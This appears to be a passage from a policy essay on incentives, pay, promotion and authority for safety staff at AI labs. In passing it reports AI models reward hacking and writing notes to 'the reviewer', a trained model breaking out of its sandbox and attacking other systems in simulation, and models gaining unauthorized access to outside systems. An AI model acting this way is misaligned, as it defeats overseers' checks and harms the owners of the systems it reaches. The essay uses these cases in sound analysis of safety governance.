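Labs can check some of a tester's judgment quickly by asking for predictions, such as whether a flaw will survive the first round of retraining. Suppose a tester makes 40 independent predictions in a year, gives each an 80% chance of being right, and is right 80% of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) would be about 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.04, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. A year of such predictions is usually enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a guesser, whereas an incident record would take decades. The predictions still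 wouldn't show whether the tester was good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a decision from February 2026 that would suit this kind of review. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. A review of the decision would record an early warning and a response that lost little time, whereas a review of output alone would record only the three lost days. Anthropic doesn't name the people who noticed the problem or say how it rewarded them.

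Anthropic also produced evidence about harm it had avoided. It trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that it knew models could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computer system) and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Engineers who remove flawed environments could cite this result in a promotion case, though it exaggerates the benefit of their everyday work because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws.

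The method has no good precedent. INSAG-4 comes nearest, advising nuclear managers to reward good attitudes to safety, but it doesn't explain how to judge a delay. The reviews would take a modest amount of time. If three reviewers each spent four hours on every file, 100 files would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person.

The most likely failure is that reviewers already know the outcome and let it influence their scores. Staff might also be afraid to put frank warnings in writing, and a promotion panel can't reward warnings that were never written. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned of such a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals.

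### Safety goals for every engineer

Making safety part of everyone's performance review would give capabilities engineers a reason to welcome a safety specialist's help. Microsoft did this for security in 2024, although its results don't show how much of its later progress came from the reviews. If each of a lab's 3,000 engineers spent two hours a week on these goals, the work would take as much time as 150 full-time jobs.

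Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes closest to setting shared safety goals at a lab. It sets public goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and notes that many require work from across the company. But these goals will improve employees' career prospects only if managers give them credit for contributing.

A vague goal such as "contribute to safety" would probably lead people to take a course and mention it in their review. Goals would work better if they concerned something the engineer controls. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. A reasonable goal for an owner would be for their environment to pass such an inspection the first time, provided someone else conducts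 it.

### Executive pay

Tying executives' pay to safety is meant to influence the people who approve launches. Boeing and Microsoft have tied small amounts of executive pay to safety or security, including $750,000 of Satya Nadella's target pay for 2025. If a lab's chief executive held $100 million in shares and a delay reduced their value by 2%, a $750,000 bonus would cover less than half of the $2 million loss. For a founder with $5 billion in shares, the loss would be $100 million, and a board is unlikely to offer a safety bonus close to that size.

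Boards can also soften a target before anyone loses money for missing it. *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund objects that companies can rebalance performance measures partway through. The article also reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors, now views some longer vesting schedules favorably even without performance targets, including one that lasts five years or more.

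An executive who had to keep shares for five years would have less reason to rush a launch before selling. But the share price would still not reflect most of the harm to people outside the company. To account for some of that harm, the board could hold back part of each executive's pay and cancel it if a decision review found that the executive had overruled a sound warning. This would cost the company little. The most likely failure is that the board would forgive executives whose products sell well. No lab appears to have announced such a scheme.

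### Names on a release

Naming safety leads alongside research leads would give safety staff credit that future employers can see. OpenAI named eight safety leads for o1 in 2024, and scientific journals already record who led each part of a study. Publishing the names costs almost nothing, but it gives rival labs a list of people to recruit.

A credited person also needs a way to disagree with what the system card says. OpenAI has accepted fairly good terms for outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which is placing six people inside the company for four months. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo says it will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because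 it is unfavorable.

A lab could offer its own safety leads the same terms for a signed note in the system card. But the outsiders have an advantage because OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions. Employees might never use the right to dissent, and readers could then mistake their silence for agreement. Named credits could also fail if the lab lists only people who are already senior.

### Moving capabilities staff into safety work

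Strong capabilities researchers who spend six months on a safety team bring their skills and some of their reputation. They also meet people whose work they may have known little about. In a comparable practice, Naval Reactors regularly rotates headquarters staff through field posts.

Anthropic has carried out the largest known transfer of this kind at a lab. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, which it thought were growing more slowly than the company's exposure to attack. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members returned to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic publicly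 described the transfer on August 31, after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

Among other improvements, the effort led Anthropic to reduce the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside company's test environment.

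The transfer shows that a lab can move many people quickly when its leaders consider the work urgent. It is weaker evidence about how safety work affects careers, because much of the work was ordinary security rather than safety research, the engineers went back to their previous jobs, and Anthropic hasn't published how the move affected their reviews. An engineer who spent three months closing security gaps would have no new feature to show a promotion panel.

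A planned rotation would avoid some of these problems. If 20 researchers a year each spent six months in safety, the lab would give up ten person-years of capabilities work. Their salaries for that time would total $8.5 million at $850,000 a year, the top of Anthropic's advertised range for reinforcement learning, and capabilities progress would be slower. The most likely failure is that managers would send the people they can most easily spare, and safety would become known as the place for weaker researchers. The lab could prevent this by requiring a safety rotation for promotion to its highest technical level.

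### Power to hold back a release

A safety lead with the power to stop a release can do so without first persuading the product team. The examples of the shuttle program and Naval Reactors suggest that this power works best when the project doesn't control the safety lead's budget or career.

Executives at the labs mostly keep this power. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's 2025 framework let an internal advisory group recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject the advice. A board committee could then reverse the leaders' decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy made the decision jointly, and the board then reviewed it. Labs have since revised some of these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind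 could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

A temporary hold would be easier for a company to accept than a permanent veto. Suppose the safety lead can hold any release for two weeks, and only a board committee can lift the hold sooner. If a week's delay costs $10 million, as in the tester's case, a hold costs at most $20 million. That is worth it if the hold lowers the chance of a $500 million incident by at least four percentage points. A panel would score every hold the same way as the tester's delay, so careless holds would hurt the lead's chances of promotion.

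Executives could get around the rule by calling a release a "preview", much as shuttle managers kept foam loss away from a review panel by treating it as familiar. They could also replace the lead. A fixed term of several years would help prevent that, as it does for the director of Naval Reactors. But a lab's board could still change the rule under commercial pressure.

### Prizes from outside the labs

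Outside prizes could make people rich and famous for safety work even if labs didn't change how they promote staff. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposed rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, for instance in interpretability, to make safety progress as lucrative as capabilities progress.

A prize would have to be enormous to compete with salaries. Suppose 500 researchers with equal chances of winning work for five years on a problem with a $100 million prize. Each researcher's expected reward is $40,000 a year. Matching a salary of $500,000 would take a prize of $1.25 billion. A smaller prize could still attract people who already have a salary, or who care more about the honor than the money.

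Prizes work best when judges can check the result. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for reports of serious security flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's bounties also cover some catastrophic risks. An early OpenAI trial of bounties for safety failures in ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions for prizes worth $20,000 in total, but Seger and colleagues report that the submissions seemed to add little to what OpenAI's own testers had found. The prize money came to about $13 per submission, so the trial doesn't show what larger prizes would achieve.

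A prize for a breakthrough in alignment would be harder to judge than one for finding a security flaw. A prize for the best score on a safety benchmark might go to whoever trained the most capable model. A prize for proving that a danger was real might come too late. In the discussion of *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a commenter suggested paying evaluators nothing until they had credible proof, then giving them a huge sum. Another replied that this could exclude capable people with no other income and give others leverage over evaluators who were short of money. Smaller prizes for each verified step would reduce both problems, but would favor work that produces quick, visible results.

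### What Europe's code and the White House accord require

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed its safety chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits its signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Its seven examples of indicators include giving staff who assess or reduce serious risks suitable incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and biased judgments. Because these are only examples, a lab could point to other signs of a healthy culture instead. The code also doesn't set a pay level, a promotion rule or a share of any bonus.

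Other parts of the code could do more for the standing of safety staff. The code commits companies to providing the people responsible for managing risk with appropriate money, information and computing power, which OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly lacked. A larger company can also satisfy the measure on responsibilities by meeting a set of conditions that includes having a senior executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product development.

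Another example in the code is not retaliating against people who report risks, including through demotion or negative evaluations. The wording appears to cover only information given to public authorities, so it might not protect someone who shares it with a nonprofit. KJZZ reports that Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

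Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers are for enforcing the Act, and companies may comply with the Act by means other than the code. The Commission could ask a signatory how it keeps its risk assessors independent, but it couldn't order a lab to promote more of them just because the code mentions incentives. There appears to be no public case of the Commission using these powers over how a lab rewards its staff.

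The American equivalent is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. None concerns pay or promotion. But the teams running the controls would report to the board committee, which could give safety staff an audience that their managers don't control.

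### Could more prestige backfire?

More prestige could attract people who want status more than they want safe AI. In pretraining, such people still have to make the training run faster, but in safety they might gain a reputation from impressive work that protects nobody. They might also leave for a capabilities team as soon as it offered more. Keeping rewards low is a poor way to screen them out, because it also turns away able people who have families to support or no strong views about AI safety yet. Labs can instead reserve the highest honors for results that other teams have reproduced or used. This works less well for research on distant risks, where a lab may have to rely on senior researchers to spot work that only looks useful.

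Measured goals also encourage gaming, by companies as well as individuals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers accused AI companies of "moving the goalposts" in their safety frameworks. Employees can game goals in subtler ways. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. The reviewers may not have been gaming anything, but a bonus for clearing warnings quickly would make such mistakes more common. The best defense is to have someone else choose the tests, keep some of them secret and inspect a sample of the decisions by hand. Gaming would still happen, so large bonuses for a single safety score are a bad idea.

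Bonuses might also weaken the motivation of people who already care about safety. In the earlier worked example, a researcher got satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of safety work and received a safety bonus of 0.19. If the bonus reduced that satisfaction by more than 38%, the researcher would do less safety work than without the bonus. Whether real bonuses affect safety researchers this much is unknown. A lab can largely avoid the problem by raising salaries, rank and computing budgets, which aren't tied to individual findings.

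A prestigious safety team could lead everyone else to treat safety as that team's job. But sharing the responsibility without having specialists can mean that nobody does the difficult work. The EU's code sensibly makes the heads of research or product responsible for the risks their work creates, and a separate executive responsible for monitoring them. Google's reliability engineers similarly send extra work back to the developers whose software caused it. A lab could send a model that fails its safety tests back to the team that trained it, which would then have to find the time to repair it.

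Status without authority usually changes little, as the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's purely advisory role suggests. But prestige affects who applies for safety jobs and whether colleagues listen to safety staff before a disagreement reaches the executives. A lab that can make only one change at first should probably give safety staff authority, then use pay and rank to attract people who can exercise it well.

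### Which options have the best evidence

No one has tested any of these options on the careers of AI safety researchers, so the ranking depends on evidence from other industries and on how well that evidence applies to AI labs.

| Rank | Option | Best evidence | Known use at AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority to stop a release, with independent pay and promotion | Detailed inquiries at NASA and Boeing, and Naval Reactors' long record | Advisers and board committees, but executives usually decide |
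| 2 | Equal levels and pay | Google's hiring standard for reliability engineers | Shared job titles and some similar salaries, but no published data on levels |
| 3 | Outside prizes | Security bounties, which pay for flaws that experts can verify | Bounties at OpenAI and Meta, but no very large prize |
| 4 | Safety goals in every review | Microsoft's technical progress and staff survey, with no comparison group | None announced |
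| 5 | Rotation | Practice at Naval Reactors and Anthropic's transfer, with no data on careers | Anthropic's temporary transfer in 2026 |
| 6 | Executive pay | Schemes at Boeing and Microsoft, with no measured effect on safety | None announced |
| 7 | Named safety leads | Theory about reputations, and credits in scientific journals | OpenAI's o1 credits in 2024 |
| 8 | Promotion for well-judged warnings and delays | Reasoning and arithmetic | None announced |

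Authority ranks first because investigators could trace particular failures to a lack of it, although they can't show how often it prevents accidents. Prizes rank third only when they reward finding flaws that judges can check, while a billion-dollar prize for solving alignment would rank last.

Promotion for good decisions is last because nobody seems to have tried it, but it would be one of the least expensive options to test. A lab could take 60 old promotion files, half from safety and half from capabilities, and remove the names and any mention of later incidents. One panel would score them under the existing criteria and another under the new ones. The files should include a few delays that experts consider unjustified. If the second panel rated the safety staff higher but also approved of the unjustified delays, the new criteria would be rewarding caution instead of good judgment.
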